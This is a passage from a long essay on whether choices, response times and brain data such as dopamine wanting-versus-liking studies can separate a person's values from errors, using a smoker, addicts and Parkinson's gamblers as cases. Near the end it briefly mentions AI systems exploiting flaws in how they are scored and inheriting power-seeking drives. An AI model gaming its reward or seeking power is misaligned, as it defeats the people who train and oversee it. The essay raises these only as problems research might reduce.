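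Accurate prediction is evidence that response times reveal what drives people's choices, but not that people are choosing well. The theorem can't show that either, because it requires the noise to average zero, so any steady push counts as part of a person's utility. Suppose abstaining is better for the smoker by 1 unit, but craving adds a steady 2 units to smoking. The gap then averages 1 unit in favour of smoking. If the noise is symmetric, he smokes on most evenings, and decisions to smoke stay ahead of decisions to abstain at every response time. The theorem's condition therefore holds, which implies that he values smoking at least as much as abstaining. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that impulsive tendencies can complicate the relation between response times and preferences, but their theorem cannot separate the impulse from the preference.

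### Correcting for a bias

Response times can correct for a bias, given an assumption about that bias. *Time is Knowledge* considers defaults, which push people towards whichever option they get if they do nothing. Suppose a clinic offers smokers a course on quitting. One version of the form enrols smokers unless they decline, and the other enrols them only if they sign up. Benkert and colleagues assume that the two defaults push a truly indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions.

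An example shows roughly why this is enough. Suppose the push makes an indifferent smoker decide in two seconds. When the default is to be in the course, the smokers who truly want it are those who accept in under two seconds, because the push adds to their own inclination. When the default is to be out, they are those who sign up and those who take more than two seconds to decline. The groups found under the two defaults must be the same size, provided the defaults shift people's inclinations without changing their order. An analyst who doesn't know the two-second figure can look for the time at which the groups match, and their size then gives the share of smokers who want the course.

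Benkert and colleagues tested their method on data that included a neutral version without a default, and its predictions were very accurate. *Who likes it more* describes another response-time method, which measures bias in survey answers. So response times can deal with some biases, but the nudge method requires the analyst to assume that the default is a distortion, that it is equally strong in both directions, and that the neutral version shows what people really want. These assumptions are easy to accept for a default on a form. Applying the method to the smoker would mean assuming that calm pushes him away from cigarettes just as strongly as craving pushes him towards them. We have no reason to believe that, and many people would say that calm isn't a distortion.

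Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation, blood pressure and brain activity may also carry information about preferences. Each would need its own bridging assumption and would have the same difficulty with a steady push.

### Whether inner differences show in behaviour

It seems we can learn things by changing parts of the brain that we can't learn by watching a person. The reader who objected to Armstrong's work on looking inside algorithms doubted this, arguing that enough external tests would reveal any inner difference. The reader also suspected that the anchoring agent's four wirings seem to matter only because we expect them to lead to different behaviour somewhere, and asked for a concrete case where they never would.

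Two mechanisms can differ inside and still produce the same output for every input. The gas grill and the electric grill cook the same meat at every setting, and Armstrong's four wirings produce the same price for every number and every object. But his diagram is unusual because each part affects only the price, whereas parts of a brain usually have several uses. If a random number raised somebody's estimate of how much they needed a keyboard, it might also change whether they packed the keyboard for a trip, and an outside observer could then discover the effect on the estimate. Most differences inside real people would therefore probably show up somewhere in their behavior.

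Armstrong gave a mainly practical answer, that messy connections make such differences hard to find. He granted that brain data might add nothing for an intelligence that could examine every counterfactual universe. He also mentioned the extreme case of an algorithm with an entire self-contained world running inside it. Anyone who cares only about inputs and outputs would have to call that world irrelevant.

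Who is right doesn't much matter for the question of values. If every inner difference shows in behaviour somewhere, a complete causal model of the smoker adds no facts about him to those in his whole policy, and his policy is compatible with every reward function. If some differences never show, the model does contain extra facts, but they are facts about how his brain produces his choices, and somebody still has to say which of them concern his values. The same is true of experiments on the brain itself, because we could count "a surgeon is stimulating these cells" as one more situation, and what the smoker does then as one more entry in his policy.

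### Cutting and stimulating

Experiments on the brain can still show which signals drive a choice. Suppose three signals affect whether the smoker lights up. Craving contributes 4 in favour of smoking, the pleasure of the taste contributes 3 in favour, and concern for his health contributes 6 against. He smokes if the total in favour is larger.

| Change to his brain | For smoking | Against | What he does |
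|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | Smokes |
| Silence the craving | 3 | 6 | Abstains |
| Silence the pleasure | 4 | 6 | Abstains |
| Silence the concern for health | 7 | 0 | Smokes |
| Double the concern for health | 7 | 12 | Abstains |

Silencing the smoker's concern for health doesn't change his decision that evening, so an experimenter who only silenced signals might conclude that the concern plays no part in it. Doubling the concern shows that it does. An experimenter who could turn each signal up and down gradually would also learn its size. For example, the smoker starts to abstain when the craving falls below 3, or when the pleasure falls below 2.

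Results like these can rule out some explanations. If strengthening whatever produces the smoker's talk of quitting makes him both talk about it more and smoke less, then the talk and the restraint share a source. That is strong evidence against the view that he talks about quitting only because his friends expect it, and his behaviour alone might never provide it.

But the table does not show which signals are errors. Most of his friends would say that the craving overrides his better judgment, and that the pleasure is something he likes about smoking. Yet silencing either one has the same effect. If the friends conclude from the second row that he really wants to abstain, they should conclude the same from the third. That conclusion is plainly wrong in the third row, where he abstains because the experimenter has removed a reason he had for smoking. Someone who thinks craving is also a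 kind of wanting will say that silencing the craving removes a reason too, whether a surgeon, a drug or a good night's sleep silenced it.

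## Whether innate reward circuits hold a person's values or train them

Silencing the smoker's craving has the same effect as silencing his pleasure in the taste, but the two might have different origins. If some brain circuits set goals from birth and the rest of the brain learns how to reach them, an analyst could look for the smoker's values in the goal-setting circuits and treat whatever the rest has learned badly as error.

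### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain in roughly this way. His *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth, but it builds a model of the world from experience and learns to predict how plans will turn out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports Byrnes's estimate that this subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain.

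His *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its wiring is largely genetic. It controls innate reactions and sends the signals, including reward, that determine what the learning subsystem learns. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who favours the theory, uses it in the magazine Asterisk to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

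Fixed circuits cannot contain concepts that a person acquires later. Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, and no gene specifies what a scientist is. To explain such reactions, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. For example, he thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter at mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe setting, as when somebody tickles a baby. Over the years, the assessor for laughter would learn to respond to subtler mixtures of safety and threat, such as a joke at a tense dinner.

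Some of the evidence for this division comes from cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) discuss atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the most types. Areas of the cortex share much the same types, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Chen and Macosko argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying one module many times, but that each innate reaction needs special hardware. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, with adjustments for breathing.

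But swallowing is a reflex, not a goal. The many cell types suggest that evolution built many special-purpose circuits, but they don't show that those circuits provide the rewards for everything else. Stimulation gives more direct evidence. Experimenters have produced thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions. In case studies, people who received stimulation in the midbrain or hypothalamus felt despair, shame or extreme generosity.

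Even so, Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as "still largely unmapped", and Marblestone accepts that the theory's details are far from validated. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea, so their support is not independent. The atlases, however, come from several teams that set out to catalogue cells.

### How reward trains an estimate

Neuroscientists understand one kind of steering signal fairly well. Some neurons deep in the brain release a burst of dopamine when a reward is better than expected, and fall quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. Their activity resembles the *reward prediction error* in reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which computer programs learn from reward:

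δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has arrived. V(now) is the estimate the learner made a moment earlier of the reward to come. V(next) is the estimate from the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner then multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on and an animal then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. After three trials, an experimenter replaces the juice with something worthless.

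| Trial | Reward | Value of the light before | δ | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

When the light comes on for the fourth time, its learned value is still 0.875, and the animal runs towards it as eagerly as before. Even after the animal is disappointed, the light has a learned value of 0.4375, although it no longer leads to anything the animal finds rewarding.

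A person's learned value for something can also be much lower than the innate reward it would produce. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. He thinks this is because learned value estimates change a great deal with direct experience and very little with reading.

### Three places to look

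An analyst who accepts this picture could look for a person's values in three places. *Innate reward* is whatever the steering circuits respond to before any learning. *Learned value estimates* are the figures the brain has attached to situations and thoughts, such as the 0.875 for the light. *Planned goals* are the outcomes a person has in mind and works towards. These three lead to different conclusions about eating cake, caring for an adopted child, and *wireheading* (stimulating one's own reward system directly, for example through an electrode).

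| | Eating cake | Caring for an adopted child | Wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | Good for anyone who is hungry, whatever their plans | Good for the company it brings, but another child might do as well | Better than any other life, if the reward signal is what counts |
| Learned value estimates | About as good as past cakes have been | Good, and tied to this particular child | Worth almost nothing before the first session and a great deal afterwards |
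| Planned goals | Bad for someone who has resolved to lose weight | Good, and so is anything that helps the child after the parent's death | Bad for most people, who have other plans |

The disagreement is mildest in an example from Byrnes, in which somebody who feels sick orders a cake for next week. The thought of cake is unpleasant at that moment, and the person's steering circuits count it as bad, but the plan is sensible because the nausea will have passed.

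Innate reward gives no reason to call adopting the child a mistake. The circuits evolved because they helped genes to spread, but their response doesn't depend on whose genes a child carries. Innate reward less easily explains why the parent cares about this child in particular. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin lists food, sex and some social interactions among the things people find rewarding from birth, but says they have to learn to value specific friendships.

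In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that innate social and moral drives respond to what is going on in a person's mind, and not only to outward behaviour. A mother could then find it rewarding to think that her daughter is happy at a distant school. But a false belief that the daughter is happy would be just as rewarding, and most parents plan for their children to really be happy.

A single session of wireheading can change the result for learned values. If the stimulation gives a reward of 100 and the learning rate is 0.5, its estimated value rises from 0 to 50, which may exceed the estimate for anything else in the person's life.

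Whether innate reward favors a life of electrical brain stimulation depends on what "reward" means. If it means the signal that reaches the learning subsystem, such a life contains more reward than any other. If it means the things that normally cause the signal, such as food and company, the electrode triggers the signal without providing the reward. The wiring is the same under both definitions, and the electrode is one of the things that can activate it. An analyst who has decided that innate reward holds a person's values must therefore still choose between the definitions.

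### Desire as a state of the reward system

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give the best argument for looking at reward first, although they don't require the rewards to be innate. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that they hold that to want something for its own sake is "to constitute" it "as a reward". Something is a reward in their sense if it triggers the kind of learning that prediction errors drive.

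Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward for him, or a sign of one, such as her approval. On their theory, he therefore wants her approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised, so he has it even when he is asleep or not thinking about it.

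A common rival theory is that wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued against this with the example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it, and he does not seem to want the radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree that he doesn't, because on their theory a disposition to act is not enough for desire.

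They take "desire" to refer to whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with wanting, and they use neuroscience to find out what that is. They conclude that it is the reward system. If they are right, we could find out what somebody wants by examining the brain, much as a chemist can find out whether a liquid is water.

The theory even separates values from errors in the smoker's case. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish between the reward that a brain predicts and the reward that it receives, and they connect desire with the reward it receives. In long-term addiction, they argue, the brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug brings. Suppose the smoker's brain predicts 10 from a cigarette but receives 4, and the harm to his health counts for 9. He smokes because 10 is more than 9, but the cigarette is not worth it to him, because 4 is less than 9.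 The error is the extra 6 in the prediction, and a neuroscientist could in principle measure it. (Berridge and Robinson, whose findings this argument draws on, interpret them differently, as a split between wanting and liking.)

Pober accepts the method but thinks that desires are states of prediction. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them out of politeness at a dinner party and loves them. If desire depends on what her reward system would treat as a reward once she got it, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along, which sounds wrong. On Pober's theory, she starts to want them when her brain begins to predict that they will be rewarding. But then the smoker's desire for the cigarette has a strength of 10, and smoking it is not a mistake. Pober points out that Arpaly and Schroeder's argument about responsibility for addiction depends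 on this difference.

Pober also argues that the structure of the reward system is incompatible with the original theory. If so, neuroscience would decide between the two theories. But the Marge example relies on our sense of when it is natural to say that somebody wants something. Two analysts could agree that the smoker's brain predicts a reward of 10 and receives 4, but disagree about which number measures his desire.

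### Reward as a trainer

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objects to treating reward as a measure of what is good. He considers an AI system that is rewarded for picking up trash. He thinks it is usually better to see the reward as strengthening the system's routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He concludes that the reward signal will not become the main thing that systems trained in this way value for its own sake.

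The juice example supports Turner. The reward r appears only in the formula that changes V, and the animal runs towards the light because of V. Replacing the juice doesn't change what the animal does until it has tasted the replacement. Turner is writing about artificial neural networks, but his point applies to people to the extent that their brains learn the same way. A child learns to talk by listening to his parents, but what he says need not be about them. Similarly, everything a person wants could come from innate rewards without the person wanting those rewards.

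Byrnes traces all human motivation to the steering subsystem, but he does not think that people judge their plans by how much reward they expect. In his example, a hunger striker experiences hunger as an intrusion and the fight for freedom as truly his own, yet Byrnes traces both motives to innate drives. If he is right, an innate origin cannot show which motives are values and which are interference, because they all have one. The striker's approval of one motive and not the other is a separate kind of evidence.

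Someone who thinks innate reward holds a person's values could reply that learned values are only estimates of it, and that experience will correct any gap between the two. This is plausible for lights and juice, which an animal can encounter hundreds of times. Three more trials without juice would take the value of the light from 0.4375 to about 0.05. But most people choose a career or raise a child only a few times, and a parent who buys life insurance will never receive any reward from the payout, so it would be strange to call the parent's concern an estimate of that reward.

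Another way to clean up the learned values would be to keep only what the person wants for its own sake and discard the means. Arpaly and Schroeder rely on a similar distinction, since they treat the desire for a means as the product of a more basic desire and a belief. Byrnes, however, claims that brain algorithms have no deep divide between final and instrumental preferences. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After a while he took it out without knowing why, because the action had acquired a value of its own.

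The formula shows how this can happen. The light's value of 0.875 is the same kind of number as one for the juice would be, and nothing marks it as a means to something else. Suppose the smoker took up cigarettes at 16 to fit in with his friends and now wants them when he is alone. A complete causal model of his brain today might include a high value for smoking but no trace of the reason he started.

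### Rewards that depend on goals

All of this assumes that the brain has rewards to learn from. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield question where these rewards come from. A program that learns to play a video game receives its score from the game. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out how much they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

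They accept that evolution fixed the brain's responses to basic needs such as hunger and fatigue. But the same hamburger is worth different amounts to someone who is hungry, someone who is nervous before an exam and a committed vegetarian, and genes seem unlikely to specify the vegetarian's response.

Their alternative extends an old theory of hunger and thirst. In this theory, the brain represents its current state and a desired state, and an action's reward is how much it reduces the distance between them. Suppose an animal is short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food. Its straight-line distance from the desired state is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A unit of water reduces this to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal prefers the water, although neither water nor food has a fixed reward.

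Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn desired states, such as financial stability, moral worth or physical health. A student who decides to become a lawyer then finds studying rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. For a smoker who has resolved to quit, an evening without cigarettes would be rewarding because of his resolution. At least for goals like these, the goal determines what is rewarding, so an analyst would be wrong to treat the rewards as the source of the goal.

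The evidence for this is suggestive. In one experiment, volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. A signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the experimenters had paid volunteers for balance, so this doesn't show that people's own goals create rewards. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour depends on liking alone, as when animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. They say they do not know where goals come from, but suspect that the way people acquire them is partly arbitrary. Some goals may be means to simpler needs, and others may come from friends and advertising.

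The psychiatrist George Ainslie also questions whether rewards are fixed in advance. He argues that people can generate reward in their own heads, and that memories and fantasies must be rewarding in this way to compete for attention. In his view, we usually attach the reward to an outside event, but the event need not be rewarding in itself.

Songbirds show how innate and learned parts of a reward system might combine. A young bird memorises the song of an older bird and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone reports that its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memorised song, and that the error signals are weaker when the bird sings to a mate. The drive to copy is innate but the song is learned, so two genetically identical birds with different tutors would find different songs rewarding. If human social and moral rewards work like this, a list of innate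 drives would leave out much of what a person finds rewarding.

### Inferring the brain's reward function

Mineault and colleagues propose that neuroscientists try to work out the brain's reward functions. They suggest tracing the connections that lead into dopamine regions, combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, and calculating rewards from prediction errors. With clean signals, the calculation only requires rearranging the formula:

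r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

On the second trial with the light, δ was 0.5, V(now) was 0.5 and V(next) was 0, so the calculated reward was 1, which is correct.

But the analyst needs to know the estimates as well as the prediction errors, because the errors alone cannot separate the enjoyment account of the smoker from the relief account. Let V be his estimate of future reward just before he smokes, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. On the enjoyment account, only the cigarette has value, and the error is 5 + 0.9 × 0 − V. On the relief account, the calm hour that follows has the value, and the error is −4 + 0.9 × 10 − V. Both equal 5 − V. During the calm hour, the error is zero on both accounts, because on the relief account his brain already expected the 10. Any two reward functions that differ only by shaping give the same errors when paired with matching estimates. A complete causal model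 would do better, because it would show whether calm itself sets off the steering circuits.

Real rewards are also more complicated than the r in the formula. Mineault and colleagues note that they have many components, shrink as the body's needs are met, and change over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko say that puberty, body fat and social dominance shift the balance between innate drives. An analyst would have to decide whether the smoker's values are the rewards he has now or the ones he had at 15. Butlin adds that people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, in which case no single function is theirs. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, as it may be, people may have no reward function at all.

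Another way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores on this kind of match had hardly risen in six years. They also cite a study in which a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate from German to English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. They conclude that current methods cannot identify the brain's objectives.

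If the project succeeded, Mineault and colleagues think it could lead to AI systems that explore more safely, have goals closer to people's, and are less likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored. They suggest screening human reward functions rather than copying them whole, so that developers can use the desirable parts and discard others, such as aggression and power-seeking.

Butlin assesses innate reward by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. He thinks such a life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include learning and play, since there is some reason to think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. But brain stimulation might score just as highly, which he counts against innate reward. He bases that judgement on philosophers' lists of what makes a life good, which include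 friendship, knowledge and achievement, and on the common view that a life of simulated experience would not be good. Neither his test nor the screening takes its standard from the reward circuits, since those that make aggression rewarding may work just as well as those that make friendship rewarding.

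## Wanting, liking and choices traced to a faulty process

Arpaly and Schroeder claim that an addict's brain predicts more reward from a drug than it receives. Their claim draws on experiments that began with rats and sugar. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and so did the psychologist Kent Berridge. He recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues assumed that wanting something and liking it always went together, until their own results changed their minds.

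### Rats that liked sugar and would not eat

In this research, *liking* is the pleasure of getting something and *wanting* is the drive to get it. How much a rat eats depends on both, because the rat has to approach the food before it can enjoy it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* therefore defends measuring liking by putting a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watching its face, as experimenters do. Rats, monkeys, apes and human babies all react to sweet tastes with expressions such as licking their lips, and to bitter ones with expressions such as gaping.

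*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change how rats reacted to sweetness. Berridge's team then used a poison to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions deep in the brain, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when sugar solution reached their tongues.

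Two further results suggest that lip-licking reflects pleasure and is not just a fixed reflex. The rats gaped at the sweet taste after the experimenters trained them to dislike it. When the rats received a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine, they showed more liking for a different sweet taste. When the team did the opposite and stimulated dopamine systems, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of liking it.

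Other researchers bred mice that could not make dopamine. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, these mice could like food and learn where to find it in a T-shaped maze, but they needed dopamine to go and get it. They learned the location after a dose of caffeine, and showed this on a later day, once the drug L-dopa had restored their dopamine. This challenges the view that all learning depends on dopamine's prediction errors.

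### The same split in people

People can report what they want and like. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes experiments that lowered volunteers' dopamine activity through drugs or diet. The volunteers rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but had less desire for more. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. These patients gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about getting them.

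In one study, cocaine users chose between two buttons. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they thought was a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo.

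This may be the clearest case of people choosing something without valuing it. The users got no pleasure from the cocaine and had no conscious desire for that button. Their reports did not match their button presses, so nobody needed to look inside their brains to see this. The rats also showed their liking in behaviour, by licking their lips. The brain manipulations changed one process and left the other alone, which gave a reason to believe that there were two.

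Measuring wanting and liking separately in the brain could help to distinguish people who smoke for different reasons. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of susceptible people react more strongly to the drug and anything associated with it, for months or years after they stop. These people may want cigarettes more and more while liking them no better. But Robinson and Berridge think many users never develop this sensitivity and take drugs for ordinary reasons, such as pleasure, company or relief from anxiety. Two people could each smoke twenty cigarettes a day, one mainly for enjoyment and the other mainly because of a sensitised dopamine system. That difference between their brains would be a fact, whatever anyone concluded about their values.

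### Gambling brought on by a medicine

Parkinson's disease impairs movement, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. These drugs also act on brain circuits involved in wanting. In 2000, doctors first reported that some patients on dopamine treatment had become pathological gamblers. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the rate of pathological gambling at 1.7–6.1% among people with Parkinson's disease, against a lifetime rate of about 0.9–2.5% in the general public.

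These ranges overlap, and the disease itself might be responsible for some of the difference. Comparisons between patients are better evidence that the drugs contribute. Impulse control problems in Parkinson's disease include gambling, compulsive shopping, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* identifies the use of dopamine agonists as their most consistent predictor. Estimates of the share of patients with such problems range from 3.5% to 58.3%, probably in part because some studies count a much wider set of behaviours than others. Doctors treat the gambling partly by changing the dopamine medicine, according to *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014).

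A retired man who has never gambled might start taking a dopamine agonist, lose his savings at a casino, stop gambling when his doctor withdraws the drug, and be horrified by what he did. Almost everyone would say the gambling did not express his values. His behaviour alone might suggest that retirement had given him a taste for risk, so this judgement seems to depend on knowing that the drug caused the gambling.

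But several features of his case support the same conclusion. The drug caused the gambling, the gambling was out of character, it ruined him, and he regrets it. We can test how much the drug's causal role matters by changing the other features. The behaviours linked to these drugs also include "hobbyism", an excessive devotion to hobbies. If the drug had made the same man take up painting, and he was delighted with it, few people would say that he only seemed to want to paint, even though the drug would have caused the painting just as it caused the gambling.

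The drug may not have acted alone. The patients most at risk of gambling include those with a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse and those who already scored high on impulsivity. The drug could therefore have strengthened a wish the man had always kept in check. His horror makes that unlikely to be the whole story, but knowing which receptors the drug stimulated doesn't rule it out.

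### Cigarettes smoked in a hot mode

Economists have used this kind of evidence to build a formal account of mistakes. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it. A cue can be anything the person has learned to associate with the drug. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until the plane nears its destination.

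In the model, a person is normally in a "cold" mode and chooses according to his preferences. A cue may put him in a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. A simplified version shows how a smoker might plan around this. He can spend an evening at a party, worth 3 to him, or at the cinema, worth 2. The harm a cigarette does to his health outweighs the pleasure by 4, so in the cold mode he would not smoke at either. But the party is full of smokers and has a 60% chance of putting him in the hot mode, compared with 10% at the cinema.

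- Party: 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6
- Cinema: 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

He goes to the cinema, although he would enjoy the party more if he could trust himself there. Years ago, when he had smoked less, the party had only a 20% chance of triggering him. It was then worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so he would have gone.

In the model, the cigarettes he smokes in the hot mode are mistakes, unlike any he smokes in the cold mode. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, a tax makes the smoker smoke less because he takes the higher price into account, but here he takes nothing into account in the hot mode. A tax might persuade him to avoid the party, but once a cue has triggered him, he smokes anyway and pays more for it. Removing the cue, for example by hiding cigarettes from view in shops, would do more good.

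The hot mode is based on neuroscience. According to the outline *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive substances interfere with how the brain forecasts near-term pleasure. They rely on the difference between wanting and liking. If the brain's wanting signal is a forecast, the addict's forecast is false, much as Arpaly and Schroeder argued, and smoking the cigarette resembles a choice based on a false belief.

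The weak point is the assumption that wanting is a forecast of pleasure. The experiments show that wanting can rise while liking stays the same, but we would also expect this if wanting were a desire in its own right rather than a prediction of pleasure. People often pursue things they do not expect to enjoy, such as a tidy house or a promise kept to someone who has died, and we do not conclude that their brains have made a bad forecast.

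Robinson and Berridge's description of addicts also makes the hot mode look less like a malfunction. They point out that addicts raise money, find a seller and negotiate a price, often in difficult conditions, and use this as evidence that addiction is more than habit. Someone who plans so well for hours seems to be pursuing a goal competently. Economists can describe this using what Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, calls state-dependent preferences, which change with a person's state of mind. The smoker then has one set of preferences in the cold mode and another in the hot mode, and he satisfies each in turn. The same dopamine system and cues fit both this description and the description of the hot mode as a malfunction.

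### The same cause and the opposite verdict

A woman with depression has stopped seeing her friends. She takes an antidepressant for some weeks, begins to see them again, and stops seeing them when she runs out of pills. The antidepressant caused her visits just as the agonist caused the gambling, yet most people would say that the antidepressant restored her and the agonist distorted him. If a choice were a mistake whenever a drug caused it, her visits would be mistakes too.

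Treatments that raise dopamine activity can be judged a distortion in one case and not in another. The mice without dopamine liked food but did not seek it, and with L-dopa they performed about as well as normal mice. Nobody would call their eating a distortion. In the gambler's case, more dopamine activity also led to more pursuit of a reward, but people do call that a distortion.

One could try to explain the difference by comparing wanting with liking. The drug brought the mice's wanting into line with their liking, while the gambler's drug presumably pushed his wanting above his liking. This explanation is better than "the drug did it" because it uses both quantities and could give different answers for two people on the same medicine. It also fits the argument in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing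 is, and that the two diverge mostly when something interferes with dopamine.

But comparing wanting with liking gives the wrong answer for depression. Many people with depression both want and enjoy things less. If the woman's wanting and liking were equally low, the comparison would show nothing wrong with her choices. If the antidepressant then raised both equally, it would show no improvement. The comparison also can't detect what most worries the smoker's friends, because he might like cigarettes exactly as much as he wants them and still be ruining his health.

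Comparing people with how they used to be works better for the woman, if she was once sociable. It would not help someone who had been depressed since childhood. It is also unclear which earlier self the gambler should be compared with. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that people with Parkinson's disease are generally known as cautious, rigid and uninterested in novelty. If the disease had been making him more cautious for years before his diagnosis, his earlier caution was also partly caused by a change in his dopamine.

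### Whether brain data bear on welfare

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the whole approach. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, they argue that evidence about the brain cannot refute economic models, because the models make no claims about the brain. When an economist calls people averse to risk, this describes the bets they accept, whether or not fear or any particular brain region is responsible. Economists traditionally count a person as better off with whatever he would choose. Gul and Pesendorfer say this is a definition of welfare, so no discovery can disprove it. Another definition could replace it, but in their view neuroscience does not offer one.

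Camerer, an economist who favours using brain data, answers the first argument with an experiment on bets whose odds are unknown. The less people disliked such bets, the less activity they had in the orbitofrontal cortex. He and his colleagues extended this trend to people with no activity there and predicted a value of 0.85 on a measure of this dislike. They then tested patients with damage to that region, whose choices gave a value of 0.82. This is good evidence that brain data can predict choices but, as with response times, not that people choose well.

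The dispute is sharper over pedestrians. American tourists in London often look the wrong way before crossing the road, and some are hit by cars. Gul and Pesendorfer describe this in standard terms, saying that a "subjective constraint" may make the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming unavailable to the tourist. Camerer replies that tourists are perfectly able to look the correct way. He compares their mistake to the Stroop task, in which people asked to name the colour of a word's ink tend to read the word aloud instead. An automatic response comes first, and people get better at overriding it with practice.

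Camerer's description is more natural, and it leads to useful predictions, for instance that tourists talking on the phone will make the mistake more often. But we know it is a mistake because we know the tourists want to stay alive, and nobody learned that from studying automatic responses. In the smoker's case, we are still trying to find out what he wants.

Bernheim (2009), in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making*, takes a position between the two sides. He sets out a sceptical argument about using neuroscience to predict choices. If two brain processes lead to the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which is real, and if they lead to different choices, the economist can simply observe the choices. This argument does not carry over to welfare, where it can matter which process is real. Gruber and Köszegi's two models of smokers, for example, predicted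 nearly the same behaviour but implied very different taxes. Bernheim calls the possible uses of neuroscience in judging what ought to happen "intriguing and largely unexplored".

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that brain data cannot disprove a definition, but their argument does not show that anyone should use their definition to decide on a cigarette tax. Applied without exceptions, the definition implies that the smoker is better off with every cigarette he lights and the gambler with every bet, as the greedy account does. An economist who uses the definition to advise a government is making a normative assumption too.

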